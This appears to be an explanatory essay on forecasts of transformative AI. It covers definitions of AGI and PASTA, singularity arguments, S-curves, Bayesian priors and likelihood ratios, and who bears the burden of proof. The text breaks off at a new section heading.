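# Can the importance of AI be overhyped? The burden of proof in forecasts of transformative AI

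## What is claimed about AI, and what it means to call a claim overhyped

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do what people otherwise do by thinking, such as translating a letter, writing a program or proving a theorem. Its best-known products today are large language models, which learn to predict the next word from enormous amounts of text and can then do many kinds of written tasks. Some researchers and executives expect later systems to change human life as deeply as farming or steam power did, and a few think the importance of this change cannot be exaggerated, while others call such forecasts hype.

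The quarrel is hard to follow from outside. "AI will change everything" bundles several claims together, and people use "hype" for two different faults.

### Transformative AI, PASTA and AGI

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the American grant-maker Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted to classify future AI systems by their effect on the world, regardless of whether they resemble human minds. The definition leaves a great deal to judgment, so he added a more detailed version, which AI could satisfy in any of three ways. It might be able to do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, which then drives the transition. It might be able to do, unaided and at roughly the cost of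 hiring people, the jobs that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time employment or earned over half of its wages. Or it might drive the transition directly, as a surveillance or military technology. A system could qualify even if it weren't conscious and lacked many human abilities.

This is a very high bar. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that Karnofsky helped to run, found that most people who encountered the definition took it to mean something like the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences, which is usually a much smaller change. To correct this, it charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. The period after the original industrial revolution stands out on the chart far more than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. By this standard, a technology could earn trillions of dollars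 and still fall well short of being transformative.

If transformative AI is defined by its consequences, nobody can be sure that a system qualifies until the transition is under way. In a later essay, *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky names a particular ability to look for. He describes a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, as a system or collection of systems that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He chooses this ability because he thinks the pace of invention is limited by the supply of human minds, which grows slowly. People could copy PASTA systems at will. If the copies were also good at finding cheaper ways to make more copies, more ideas would lead to more artificial researchers, which would produce still more ideas. Karnofsky also wanted to avoid arguments over "artificial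 general intelligence", since he thinks something narrower would be enough to remake the world.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the more familiar term, but its meaning is less settled. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) use it loosely for AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across a range of tasks, which fairly captures what most definitions share. Beyond that, usage varies widely. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a survey from two decades ago that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence alone. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the science writer George Musser distinguishes breadth from level of ability, which people now conflate. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task. The earliest large language models were barely articulate, but they could be asked about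 almost anything, and one Google executive he interviewed thinks that AGI arrived with them. Another researcher in the same article denies that even today's far stronger systems qualify, because they must be trained on most of the internet to learn what they know.

The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models under human review, defines AGI as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. It cites a large survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions account for much of the apparent disagreement about dates, but not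 all of it, because people who share a definition, an employer and the same data still come to very different views.

### Four claims under one slogan

Someone who says that AI will change everything may be asserting any of the following:

- that the effects would be enormous if transformative AI came (a claim about size);
- that it will probably come at some time or other (eventual arrival);
- that it will come soon (timing);
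- that present systems can already do remarkable things (present ability).

These are separate claims, and different evidence bears on each. Karnofsky's 2021 essay *Forecasting transformative AI* is unusual in estimating the probability of each separately. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. If it does come, he thought there was at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them would soon stop being the main force in world events. Multiplying that 50% by the two thirds gives at least a one-in-three chance that both happen this century. Because the estimates are separate, a reader can dispute the dates but accept the estimate of AI's impact, or the reverse, and say exactly where they disagree.

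Most speakers don't separate claims about how much AI will matter from claims about when it will arrive. Suppose the founder of a drug-discovery company tells investors that AI able to run a whole laboratory by itself will matter more than the steam engine, and that it will exist by the end of next year. Every economic historian in the room agrees with the comparison to the steam engine, but the best available evidence gives such AI a 10% chance of arriving by that date. The founder is then right about importance but has badly overstated the timing by treating a 10% chance as a certainty. An audience persuaded of the importance may accept the date too. Critics can also confuse different claims. An investor who shows that the company's current software cannot plan a simple experiment has refuted a claim about present ability that the founder never made. This is some evidence against the date,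 but almost none against the importance.

Claims about what AI can do now should be the easiest to check, but they are not, mainly because their terms are loosely defined. Early in 2026, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put himself at "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI. Jensen Huang, who heads the chip-maker Nvidia, went further and said that AGI already existed. He meant an AI agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he conceded that 100,000 such agents had no chance of building a company like Nvidia. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Huang said that "AGI has arrived" and Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." As AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) observes, neither man offered a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence,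 and the field has no generally accepted test.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to earlier announcements that AGI had arrived, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that such claims succeed only by weakening the term. They say AGI used to mean robust competence in unfamiliar situations, and that the people announcing its arrival have substituted high scores on fixed tests or the ability to do a share of paid work. They have a point about the substitution, but how we define AGI doesn't settle what the machines can do, and a system that fails the older definition could still be transformative in Karnofsky's sense.

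### Two meanings of "overhyped"

CFG, a European think tank, began its research on AI hype by asking people what they meant by the term. CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype* reports no common answer. Some interviewees meant start-up valuations, some meant firms that put the AI label on products where AI hardly matters, and some meant predictions of when new abilities would appear. Most of these uses amount to one of two complaints.

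Calling a claim overhyped can mean that it is stated more strongly than the evidence allows. In *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, the philosopher Kristen Intemann (2022) defines hype more narrowly, as inappropriate exaggeration of the benefits of some piece of science. She argues that going beyond the evidence isn't enough to make a claim hype, because nearly every scientific generalisation or prediction does that. Hype also need not contain a falsehood. Her example is a 2016 newspaper story about a stem-cell trial, whose headline described researchers as "stunned" that a stroke patient could walk. The trial had eighteen patients and could test only whether the treatment was safe. The article included those facts, but its emphasis invited readers to conclude that the treatment worked. Intemann accepts that calling an exaggeration "inappropriate" involves a value judgment about what a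 given audience needs in order to decide well, so two people could agree on every fact about an AI system and still disagree about whether an enthusiastic description of it is hype. In the AI debate, critics also object to exaggerated dangers, so the word needs to cover those as well as benefits.

The other complaint is about attention and money. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) treats hype as a social event that draws attention, makes it seem that a window of opportunity is closing, and feeds speculative investment. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) connects this with exaggeration, arguing that inflated articles, posts and endorsements produce much of the excitement they report. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus spoke of "literally a trillion dollar bet" on AGI being close, in a lecture that R&D World quotes.

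Judging this second complaint requires some idea of how much attention AI deserves. The usual measure is expected importance, the size of an effect weighted by its probability. CFG applies a rougher test, which is whether AI is already causing substantial changes or there is a plausible case that transformative ones are near. Using data up to about early 2025, it found inflated valuations alongside real abilities and revenue.

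A claim can be exaggerated without the investment behind it being excessive, and vice versa. The drug-discovery founder exaggerates, but a one-in-ten chance of a technology as important as the steam engine might still justify a lot of investment. And a firm that describes its product accurately may sell its shares at an absurdly high price because buyers share the general enthusiasm.

### Burden of proof, priors and likelihood ratios

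To judge that a claim goes beyond its evidence, we need some idea of how much evidence it requires. The burden of proof is the duty to supply that evidence. Karnofsky illustrates it with everyday claims. When someone says "my startup is going to be the next Google", listeners recall how many startups there have been and how few became anything like Google. When someone says that college will be obsolete in ten years, listeners recall that it has lasted for centuries. In each case, a simple comparison with the past gives the claim a low starting probability, and the speaker has to explain what makes this case different.

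That starting probability is the prior: the probability one gives a claim before considering the evidence in question. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule combines the two. It takes its simplest form with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4:

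posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds after one has taken the evidence into account.

Suppose a smoke alarm goes off one night. In this invented example, the chance of a fire in the house on any one night is 1 in 10,000, so the prior odds are 1 to 9,999. If there is a fire, the alarm sounds 95% of the time. If there is none, dust or a failing battery still sets it off 0.5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.005, or 190. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 190 to 9,999, or about 1 to 53. The probability of a fire is therefore a little under 2%, so the house is very probably not on fire even though the alarm is strong evidence that it is.

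Now suppose the sleeper also smells smoke, and that among nights when the alarm has sounded, this smell is 50 times more common with a fire than without one. The odds of a fire rise to 9,500 to 9,999, a probability of about 49%. The comparison is limited to nights when the alarm has sounded because the two signs may share a cause. If burnt toast often causes both the noise and the smell, the smell adds much less than it would alone, and anyone who multiplies as though the two were independent will be far too confident.

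The same arithmetic measures the burden of proof. The likelihood ratio needed is the target odds divided by the prior odds. Bringing the fire to even odds takes evidence with a combined ratio of 9,999, while a claim that starts at one chance in ten needs a ratio of only 9. The burden therefore depends heavily on who chooses the prior. The strength of evidence also depends on how likely that evidence would be if the claim were false. If founders seeking money speak with total confidence whether or not their dates are sound, this founder's confidence has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change the odds.

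How probable a claim needs to be depends on what someone plans to do about it. If a person wakes up and thinks there is a 2% chance that the house is on fire, it would be an overstatement to shout that it is, but sensible to get up and look, because looking takes a minute and they could lose everything in a fire. Likewise, a forecast of transformative AI can be too improbable to believe outright but probable enough to prepare for.

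Fisher and Severini call the opposing camps transformationalists and skeptics. Strong transformationalists believe AI will inevitably transform society, while weak ones believe this is likely. Weak skeptics accept long-range forecasting but dispute the rates and models in use. Strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully forecast technology so far ahead. The two camps disagree about six kinds of evidence: starting probabilities, economic history and growth models, the record of past AI forecasts, measured trends in what AI systems can do, experiments and data from AI in use, and expert judgment.

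## The argument that AI's importance cannot be exaggerated

Strong transformationalists have an argument that would make most of that evidence unnecessary. If AI is certain to bring the largest change in history, nobody needs growth models or past forecasts to find out whether the change is coming, and it makes little sense to call it overhyped. Several authors have contributed parts of this argument over about forty years. In its strongest form it runs as follows:

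1. Intelligence drives all other progress, so a greater intelligence would speed up everything that human intelligence has achieved.
2. Nothing in principle prevents people from building machines more intelligent than themselves.
3. Such machines would give their owners so large an advantage that competition ensures somebody will build them.
4. The largest change in human history is therefore coming.
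5. No description of that change can be too strong.

The premises come mainly from Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer. In a short 1983 piece for the magazine *Omni*, he predicted that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then pass far beyond human understanding. He called this point a singularity, by analogy with the centre of a black hole. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes part of the piece in its entry *Singularity*.

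Ten years later, Vinge gave his reasons in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He argued that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, because the world has to test each variation. Humans can ask "what if" in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such tests even faster would leave us as far behind as we have left the animals. He also quoted the mathematician I. J. Good, who had pointed out in the 1960s that designing machines is itself intellectual work. A machine better than any person at all intellectual work could therefore design even better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion".

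Vinge claimed that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He thought that even governments in deadly fear of it could not stop progress towards it. Every advance in automation, he argued, brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that bans one only ensures that somebody else gets it first.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) and several books, the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that technological progress as a whole is exponential, growing by a roughly constant percentage each year. Extending this curve, he expects human and artificial intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, says he treats the trend as proof that the Singularity is both near and inevitable.

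Fisher and Severini find the same reasoning in more recent work by people who run AI companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a "Moore's Law for everything" in a 2021 essay. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Altman extended it to technology in general and called the resulting future both "unimaginably great" and "unstoppable". Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later ran Microsoft's AI division, also treats continued exponential growth as certain in *The Coming Wave* (2023). He attributes it sometimes to technology itself and sometimes to demand, falling costs and the incentives of inventors and executives.

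The usual reference for the final step is the Importance Principle, one of 23 AI principles promoted by the Future of Life Institute, a research and campaigning organisation. The principle, as given in *Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History* (Conn, 2017), is fairly cautious. It says that advanced AI "could" represent a profound change in the history of life on Earth and that people should plan for it with "commensurate care and resources". Roman Yampolskiy, a researcher Conn interviewed, went much further. He called human-level AI the most impactful event in human history and said it was "impossible to over-prepare for it".

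### How well the premises hold up

Intelligence clearly matters a great deal to progress, but progress also needs other things, such as time for experiments. A researcher who wants to know whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years has to wait about five years, however fast they think. According to Vinge, machines could replace much of this waiting with simulation. The main dispute here is probably over how far that is possible, because a simulated patient is only as accurate as the biology people have already learned, largely by experiment.

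Fisher and Severini describe the general problem in terms of bottlenecks, obstacles that hold up progress until someone finds a way around them. Progress stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster than the innovations that clear them, and continues steadily if the two grow at the same rate. It runs away only if innovations persistently outgrow bottlenecks. Greater intelligence would help innovations do this but doesn't guarantee it. The premise therefore supports a large effect more strongly than an unlimited one.

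The oldest objections to machine intelligence come from philosophers of mind. John Searle and Colin McGinn argued from the early 1980s that people understood intelligence and consciousness too poorly to build them, and Searle doubted that anything non-biological could have a mind. They may be right about minds, but a machine that designed excellent vaccines without understanding anything would still transform medicine, and it would meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI.

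Fisher and Severini report a more practical objection from the economist Daron Acemoglu. He argues that where there is no good information about what counts as success, AI has to learn mostly by copying people, so it won't do better than they do. This is a serious point about management or design, where good results are hard to measure. It doesn't apply to tasks with a clear measure of success, such as chess, where the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s.

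Even if superhuman machines are possible in principle, that tells us very little about when anyone could build them. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop whose participants generally agreed that minds could exist on non-biological hardware but disagreed about how much hardware this would take. Some thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power, while others thought they might be ten billion times too weak. If computing power doubled every two years, the smaller gap would close in about 20 years and the larger one in about 66. Vinge conceded that if the larger figure was right, the Singularity might never happen, because hardware progress would level off first.

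Vinge took some confidence from the number of routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become intelligent by themselves, large networks might do so together with their users, people might become superhuman by working closely with machines, or biologists might improve the brain. If each route has a 30% chance of success and the four are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. But Vinge says that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware. If those three succeed or fail together, there are in effect only two routes, and the chance drops to 51%.

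His claim about competition also depends on how many competitors there are, because a ban hands the technology to somebody else only if somebody else can build it. CFG reports that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon spent nearly $170 billion on AI in the first three quarters of 2024. If the most advanced systems require spending anywhere near this scale, few organisations can build them, and governments could watch those few fairly closely. Falling costs would gradually weaken this point. CFG also cites a claim from inside OpenAI that the price of AI models fell by 99% in 18 months, although a lower price for using a model doesn't mean the next one is cheap to train.

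### Exponential curves and S-curves

The schedule, unlike the premises about intelligence and competition, rests on the shape of a curve. Kurzweil's long-standing opponent on this subject is the forecaster Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's own book *The Singularity Is Near*. Modis argues that anything that grows under competition eventually meets a limit. It then follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. The two kinds of growth differ by one term:

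exponential: growth per year = r × x

S-curve: growth per year = r × x × (1 − x/K)

Here x is the growing quantity, r is its initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. While x is far below K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the two curves almost coincide. The percentage by which the S-curve has fallen below the exponential always equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. Something that has reached 5% of its ceiling is therefore only 5% below the exponential path, and ordinary measurement error can easily hide a gap that small. This means we can't learn much from early data about whether there is a ceiling, or where it is.

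*Comments on Vinge's Singularity* includes a similar objection, stated in words. One contributor thought that some "resistive term", such as equipment failures, power cuts or the anger of people left behind, was always present and would remove any singularity.

Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves, but argues that a new technology takes over as the old one levels off, so progress as a whole continues to accelerate. He counts the shrinking of transistors on chips as the fifth method of computing to produce exponential growth. The four transitions between these methods are evidence that replacements do turn up, but they all come from computing hardware and don't guarantee a fifth. The evidence gets weaker as he extends the curve back through human tools, brains and the origin of life to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang. These events have no obvious unit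 in common, so the trend depends a good deal on which ones he chooses to plot.

The historian Henry Adams had tried something similar a century earlier. He derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal production doubled, and extended it to human thought. He predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The prediction failed, and steady exponential growth could not have fulfilled it, because a quantity that doubles at regular intervals is finite at every date.

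In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected the share of people using it to level off at about 72%. Fisher and Severini put the later figure for the United States at about 92% and still rising. Modis had presented the forecast as notional, and it would be unfair to judge his whole method by it. But it should have been an easy case. A share of the population can't exceed 100%, so an S-curve was clearly the right shape, yet he still put the ceiling much too low.

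So someone can be right that growth must end and badly wrong about when. In reply to Modis, Kurzweil said that they simply disagreed about how long the S-curves would take to level off. This is sensible, but it means giving up the claim to proof, because no general law of progress can settle how long a particular trend will last. That requires evidence about the trend itself.

### Likely and inevitable

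Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who used to lead Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes a more careful version of the argument. In 2009 he held that humanity would reach a "posthuman" condition if present trends in technology continued indefinitely and superintelligence turned out to be technically feasible. He thought both were likely but said neither was guaranteed. In Fisher and Severini's terms, this makes him a weak transformationalist.

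Bostrom's version seems to be the strongest that the premises can support. If each of the three premises had a 90% probability and they were independent, the chance that all three hold would be about 73%. The premises probably aren't independent, so the true figure could be higher, but it can't reach 100% when the premises are only likely.

Fisher and Severini count Vinge among the strong transformationalists, which fits some of his writing. In his 1993 paper, he called the Singularity an inevitable consequence of human competitiveness and the possibilities of technology. But he also allowed in that paper that "maybe it won't happen at all", and his famous sentence about competition begins with "if". In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he described the Singularity as "not at all a sure thing" and as the most likely scenario that wasn't a catastrophe. He then gave a talk about the alternatives,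 *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) still considered it the most likely non-catastrophic outcome and still expected it between 2005 and 2030. That judgment sets aside every future in which a nuclear war or some other disaster comes first. He had made the same exception in 1983, when he wrote that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between.

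### Why enormous stakes don't rule out exaggeration

Even if the first four steps are sound and the largest change in history is coming, the last step doesn't follow. The size of the change is a separate claim from its probability, its date and the abilities of present systems. If measurements put the chance of a ten-kilometre-wide asteroid hitting the Earth next March at one in a million, an astronomer who announces that it will hit has exaggerated wildly, however bad the collision would be.

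Treating the stakes as infinite doesn't help the argument either. AI's expected importance would then be infinite whether the probability was 1% or 99%, but someone who claimed 99% when the evidence supported 1% would be just as wrong as if the stakes were finite. Infinite stakes also wouldn't put AI ahead of other priorities. Preventing nuclear war, for example, has some chance of preserving the same infinitely valuable future, so its expected importance would be infinite too.

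The more unimaginable the change is, the harder it is to know that it will be good. Vinge thought that events after the Singularity would be as far beyond us as opera is beyond a flatworm. If so, people who predict a paradise have no better grounds than people who predict a wasteland. We might still have grounds for expecting the change to be big, but Altman's phrase "unimaginably great" also implies that it will be good.

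Yampolskiy's remark about preparation is wrong because preparing for AI takes money and skilled people that could go to other problems, so at some point more of it would do more harm than good. Finding that point requires comparing costs and probabilities. The Importance Principle calls for "commensurate" care, which implies that there can be too much. Toby Walsh, another AI researcher in Conn's article, complained that the principle would apply equally well to the steam engine, the internet or fire. If he is right, the principle is sound advice about any technology that might change society, but it doesn't establish how much attention AI in particular should get.

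### Whether AI gets too much attention or too little

The philosopher Michael Huemer argues in *Is AI Over-Hyped?* that it is. The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog replied in *Michael Huemer Is Wrong About AI Hype* that AI is underhyped overall, but that people are hyping the wrong things. He thinks complaints about AI using water and electricity and plagiarising art are mostly bogus, and that people neglect a real chance that AI will soon upend the world and produce faster economic growth than any in history.

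Huemer titles one section of his article "It Couldn't Very Well Be Under-Hyped". One argument for this view is that well-known people already predict that AI will bring paradise or human extinction, and it's hard to think of a stronger claim. But this argument concerns only the strongest claims in circulation. AI could still be underhyped, in the sense of getting too little attention, if most voters and officials ignored those claims and the claims had a reasonable chance of being true.

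Bentham's Bulldog supports his view with two trends. The length of the tasks that AI can perform consistently has doubled about every seven months, and the number of AI models that people can run at once has grown 25-fold a year. If both trends continue, AI systems will be able to replace most human researchers after a few more doublings. Even if AI then stopped getting smarter, he argues, the effect would be like multiplying the number of researchers by 25 each year. After three years there would be the equivalent of more than 15,000 times as many researchers, so the conclusion depends heavily on how long the number of models keeps growing at that rate. The conclusion also holds only if AI that can finish long tasks in tests can do a researcher's whole job.

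He is inconsistent about how probable he thinks this is. He first speaks of a "real, non-trivial chance" that such AI will arrive soon, then in the next paragraph explains why he thinks it "likely". A one-in-ten chance is non-trivial, but "likely" implies better than even odds. His claim that AI is underhyped may need only the lower probability, since even a one-in-ten chance of so large a change could deserve far more attention than it gets. He also says that AI would probably upend the world even if it took forty years to arrive, a claim about the size of the change that doesn't depend on the trends.

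His case is stronger against people who deny what AI can already do. In *"The AI Con" Con* he reviews *The AI Con* by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who argue that AI is massively overhyped and mostly useless. He replies that their description would have been accurate enough for the systems of 2020, and notes that they admit to not using the technology. If he describes the book fairly, it understates what AI can do now, but that wouldn't show that anyone's forecast for 2030 is right.

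CFG's test for judging attention to AI directly is whether AI already causes substantial changes or may plausibly soon cause transformative ones. CFG deliberately sets a lower bar for "transformative" than Karnofsky does, counting any radical change in welfare, wealth or power, even if it is not comparable to the industrial revolution. Its test looks at what AI does best, since people can choose to use AI only where it is strong. A system that miscounts letters in a word may still predict protein shapes better than any person can.

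The test is a good way to reject the claim that AI deserves no special attention. It is much less useful for judging whether AI gets too much, because "plausible" has no number attached and neither condition includes an amount. The largest technology companies would pass it just as easily if they had spent ten times as much. People can choose to use AI only where it works well, so it makes sense to judge its benefits by its best results, but much of the harm may come from people who rely on it where it works badly.

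### How belief in inevitability can bring about what it predicts

Attention and money also affect how soon transformative AI arrives, so forecasts of it can be partly self-fulfilling. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believe it is. A company that expects AGI to arrive regardless of what the company does has a strong reason to build it first. It raises money and hires researchers, and its systems improve. Its rivals take the improvement as a sign that they were right to expect AGI and need to hurry.

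The press and public can also become part of this process. Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, traces the excitement over chatbots such as ChatGPT to prominent Silicon Valley figures and a media frenzy, which influenced the public and politicians and drew strength from them in turn. Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, in LSE's *Should you believe the AI hype?* (2026), worry about the effect on democracy. They argue that public talk about AI has gone beyond what the technology warrants, leaving people less room to debate and control it. Voters have little reason to argue about whether they want an outcome if they think it is inevitable.

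Belief, money and effort can bring AGI forward only if it is feasible. Generations of alchemists failed to turn lead into gold by chemistry, despite being confident that they could.

How much expectations matter also depends on what the competitors want. Suppose two laboratories must each decide whether to race or slow down. If each most wants both to slow down and least wants to be the only one that does, each should do whatever it expects the other to do. Persuading them that AGI is inevitable could then start a race that neither wanted. But if each would rather win alone than have both slow down, it will race regardless of what it expects the other to do. To stop that race, somebody would have to change the rewards, for example through inspections and penalties. Vinge's argument depends on the competitors being in this second situation and on nobody being able to change the rewards.

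In September 2026 the heads of AI laboratories called for slower development. This counts against the idea that technology advances regardless of what people choose, because people who help to set the pace evidently think it can change. It counts much less against Vinge, who expected people to be afraid but thought fear wouldn't stop development. A laboratory may ask everyone to slow down together because it believes that slowing down alone would let a rival take the lead, and a company that is ahead may also have commercial reasons to ask. Even a successful slowdown might only delay transformative AI by some years, which would undermine forecasts about timing but not the claim that it will eventually arrive. An agreement to slow down would be stronger evidence against inevitability if outsiders could verify it and it held for years while at least one party had the means and the motive to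 break it.

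## How the burden of proof is assigned

If transformative AI isn't certain, somebody has to produce evidence about how likely it is, and each side tends to think the other side should. Skeptics say that people who predict the largest change in history should prove it. Transformationalists reply either that AI keeps improving, so people who expect the improvement to stop should explain why, or that the danger is too great to wait for proof. Some writers instead count the assumptions behind each forecast and ask for more evidence from the side that needs more assumptions. These rules can lead to opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and each has a flaw.

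### Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence

When Karnofsky first encountered forecasts that transformative AI would arrive this century, he thought they were so wild that they needed very good arguments. He still considers this a reasonable first reaction, but he wanted to know what lay behind it. He suggests that people who find a claim too wild to believe usually have in mind a simple way of looking at it that makes it seem unlikely. That simple view can be relevant even if it leaves a lot out. For example, listeners may judge a founder's promise to build the next Google by how most startups have fared.

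Someone who finds transformative AI too wild should be able to name the comparison behind that reaction, perhaps with past economic growth, which has never been so fast, or with earlier AI forecasts, which failed, so that others can debate whether the comparison is a good one and how much evidence would overcome it. Karnofsky considers several comparisons and concludes that well-researched forecasts can be credible even if they involve a lot of guesswork.

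Karnofsky objects to broader versions of the rule. Unless the evidence is overwhelming, some people refuse to believe anyone who says their own cause is hugely important, or any claim without a solid expert consensus behind it. But presumably some people will live in the most important century in history. Karnofsky distrusts any rule that would reliably lead those people to deny it, because they may not have overwhelming evidence when they need it.

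His objection works against rules that ignore evidence, but less well against a low prior. Suppose 1,000 people each hold a lottery ticket and only one wins. A faulty scanner is 100 times more likely to beep for the winning ticket than for a losing one. If it beeps for yours, your odds of having won are 100 to 999, or about 9%. Everyone who hears a beep should think they have probably lost. The winner will be wrong, but that doesn't make it a bad rule. Throwing the ticket away would be a worse error. Similarly, people in the most important century needn't conclude that they live in it, as long as their rule lets them take a 9% chance seriously.

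The rule came up in January 2026 in the comments on *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, an essay by the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026). An AI researcher who comments as fergusq argued that the probability of artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, arriving in any one decade is well below 1%, because there are so many decades in which it could arrive. Evidence would be needed to overcome this prior, and fergusq saw little or none. In their view, language models lack abilities that general intelligence requires, such as noticing what one can't do and learning it efficiently.

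Chappell replied that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a decade that has already seen surprising progress in AI and in which a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously. In response, fergusq cited Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. Computing must have seemed to her to be moving incredibly fast, yet nobody built a general-purpose digital computer until 1945. Chappell said that Lovelace could have been 99% sure that progress would soon hit an obstacle and still have thought rapid progress more likely in her time than in most others. That is a fair answer, since he was only defending a small chance.

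Their disagreement was really about the reference class. Comparing the present only with decades of rapid AI progress uses more of what we know than comparing it with all decades. But there have been very few such decades and none has produced superintelligence, so we can't infer much from them about how high the probability should be.

"Extraordinary" also has several meanings. A claim can contradict well-tested science, predict a kind of event that rarely happens, or describe enormous consequences. The first two make a claim less probable, but enormous consequences alone don't. Astronomers expect the Sun to make the Earth uninhabitable one day, for example, and ordinary physics is enough to support that prediction. David Mathers, also commenting under Chappell's essay, thought that AGI within 100 years was not extraordinary in the way that supernatural claims are, or even in the way that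 Scotland winning the next football World Cup would be. He seems right that AGI breaks no known scientific law. But changes on the scale of the industrial revolution are rare, which is a good reason to start with a low probability of one in any particular decade.

Mathers also noticed that he and fergusq had already seen most of the same evidence. He could have told someone new to the subject why he took AGI seriously, but fergusq interpreted the same evidence differently. Asking one side to prove its case helps most when that side knows something the other doesn't.

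### Whoever expects a trend to break must say why

People often respond to charts of AI progress by saying that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, or S-curves. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) agrees that this is technically true, because nothing can grow forever, but he finds the reply annoying. It also doesn't indicate when the growth will stop.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that AI will never reach some worrying level. They can model the causes of progress, such as the growth of data centres and the speed at which algorithms improve, and explain where existing forecasting models went wrong. Or they can admit that they don't understand the causes, in which case, it argues, they should default to Lindy's Law, which predicts that something that has lasted a long time will probably last a good while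 longer.

In its simplest form, the law gives a trend that has lasted T years the following chance of lasting at least s more:

chance of continuing = T / (T + s)

A seven-year-old trend has a 7/9 chance (about 78%) of lasting another two years, and so a 22% chance of stopping sooner. Alexander gives the 22% figure for AI, although he admits he doesn't know what the underlying assumption about how long trends last would mean in AI's case.

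The formula is less helpful to transformationalists than it looks. If transformative AI needs another ten years of progress at the present rate, a seven-year-old trend has only a 41% chance of lasting long enough. If it needs twenty, the chance is 26%. The answer also depends on when the trend is thought to have begun. Someone who thinks it began two years ago should give it a 50% chance of ending within two years, while someone who traces it back fourteen years should give it 12.5%. The formula also applies only to things without a natural lifespan. A book that has been in print for 90 years may well be in print for another 90, but a 90-year-old person shouldn't expect to reach 180. We still have to look at the causes of AI progress to know whether it has a natural lifespan.

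Moore's Law shows how someone can meet this burden. By 1995 it had held for about three decades, and anyone who expected it to fail the following year would have needed a good reason. Someone who said it must fail eventually had a good reason, because transistors can't be smaller than atoms. That limit also allowed a rough estimate of the date. A skeptic about AI could likewise point to limits on money or electricity, or to the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Fisher and Severini cite research suggesting that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years.

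The rule also applies only to the quantity the trend measures. If a chess program's rating has climbed by 50 points a year for a decade, a person who expects it to stop climbing next year should say why. But a person who predicts that the program will soon write good novels needs a separate argument. Similarly, even if the length of tasks that AI can complete in tests has risen without interruption, forecasters still have a lot to prove about the world economy.

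Forecasters who have changed their minds should also explain why. Suppose someone in 2016 gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, and now gives it 60%. Their odds have gone from 1:9 to 3:2, so they must have seen evidence that is 13.5 times as probable if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. The continued improvement of AI may not be evidence that strong, because AI would probably have improved either way. They need to point to results that would have been surprising if AGI were still far off.

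People looking at the same evidence can also have good reasons to want different things proved. An investor about to put her savings into AI companies will lose money if progress stops, so she wants proof that it will continue. An official responsible for public safety has more to fear if progress continues, and may want proof that it will stop.

### When the stakes are high, a small chance is enough

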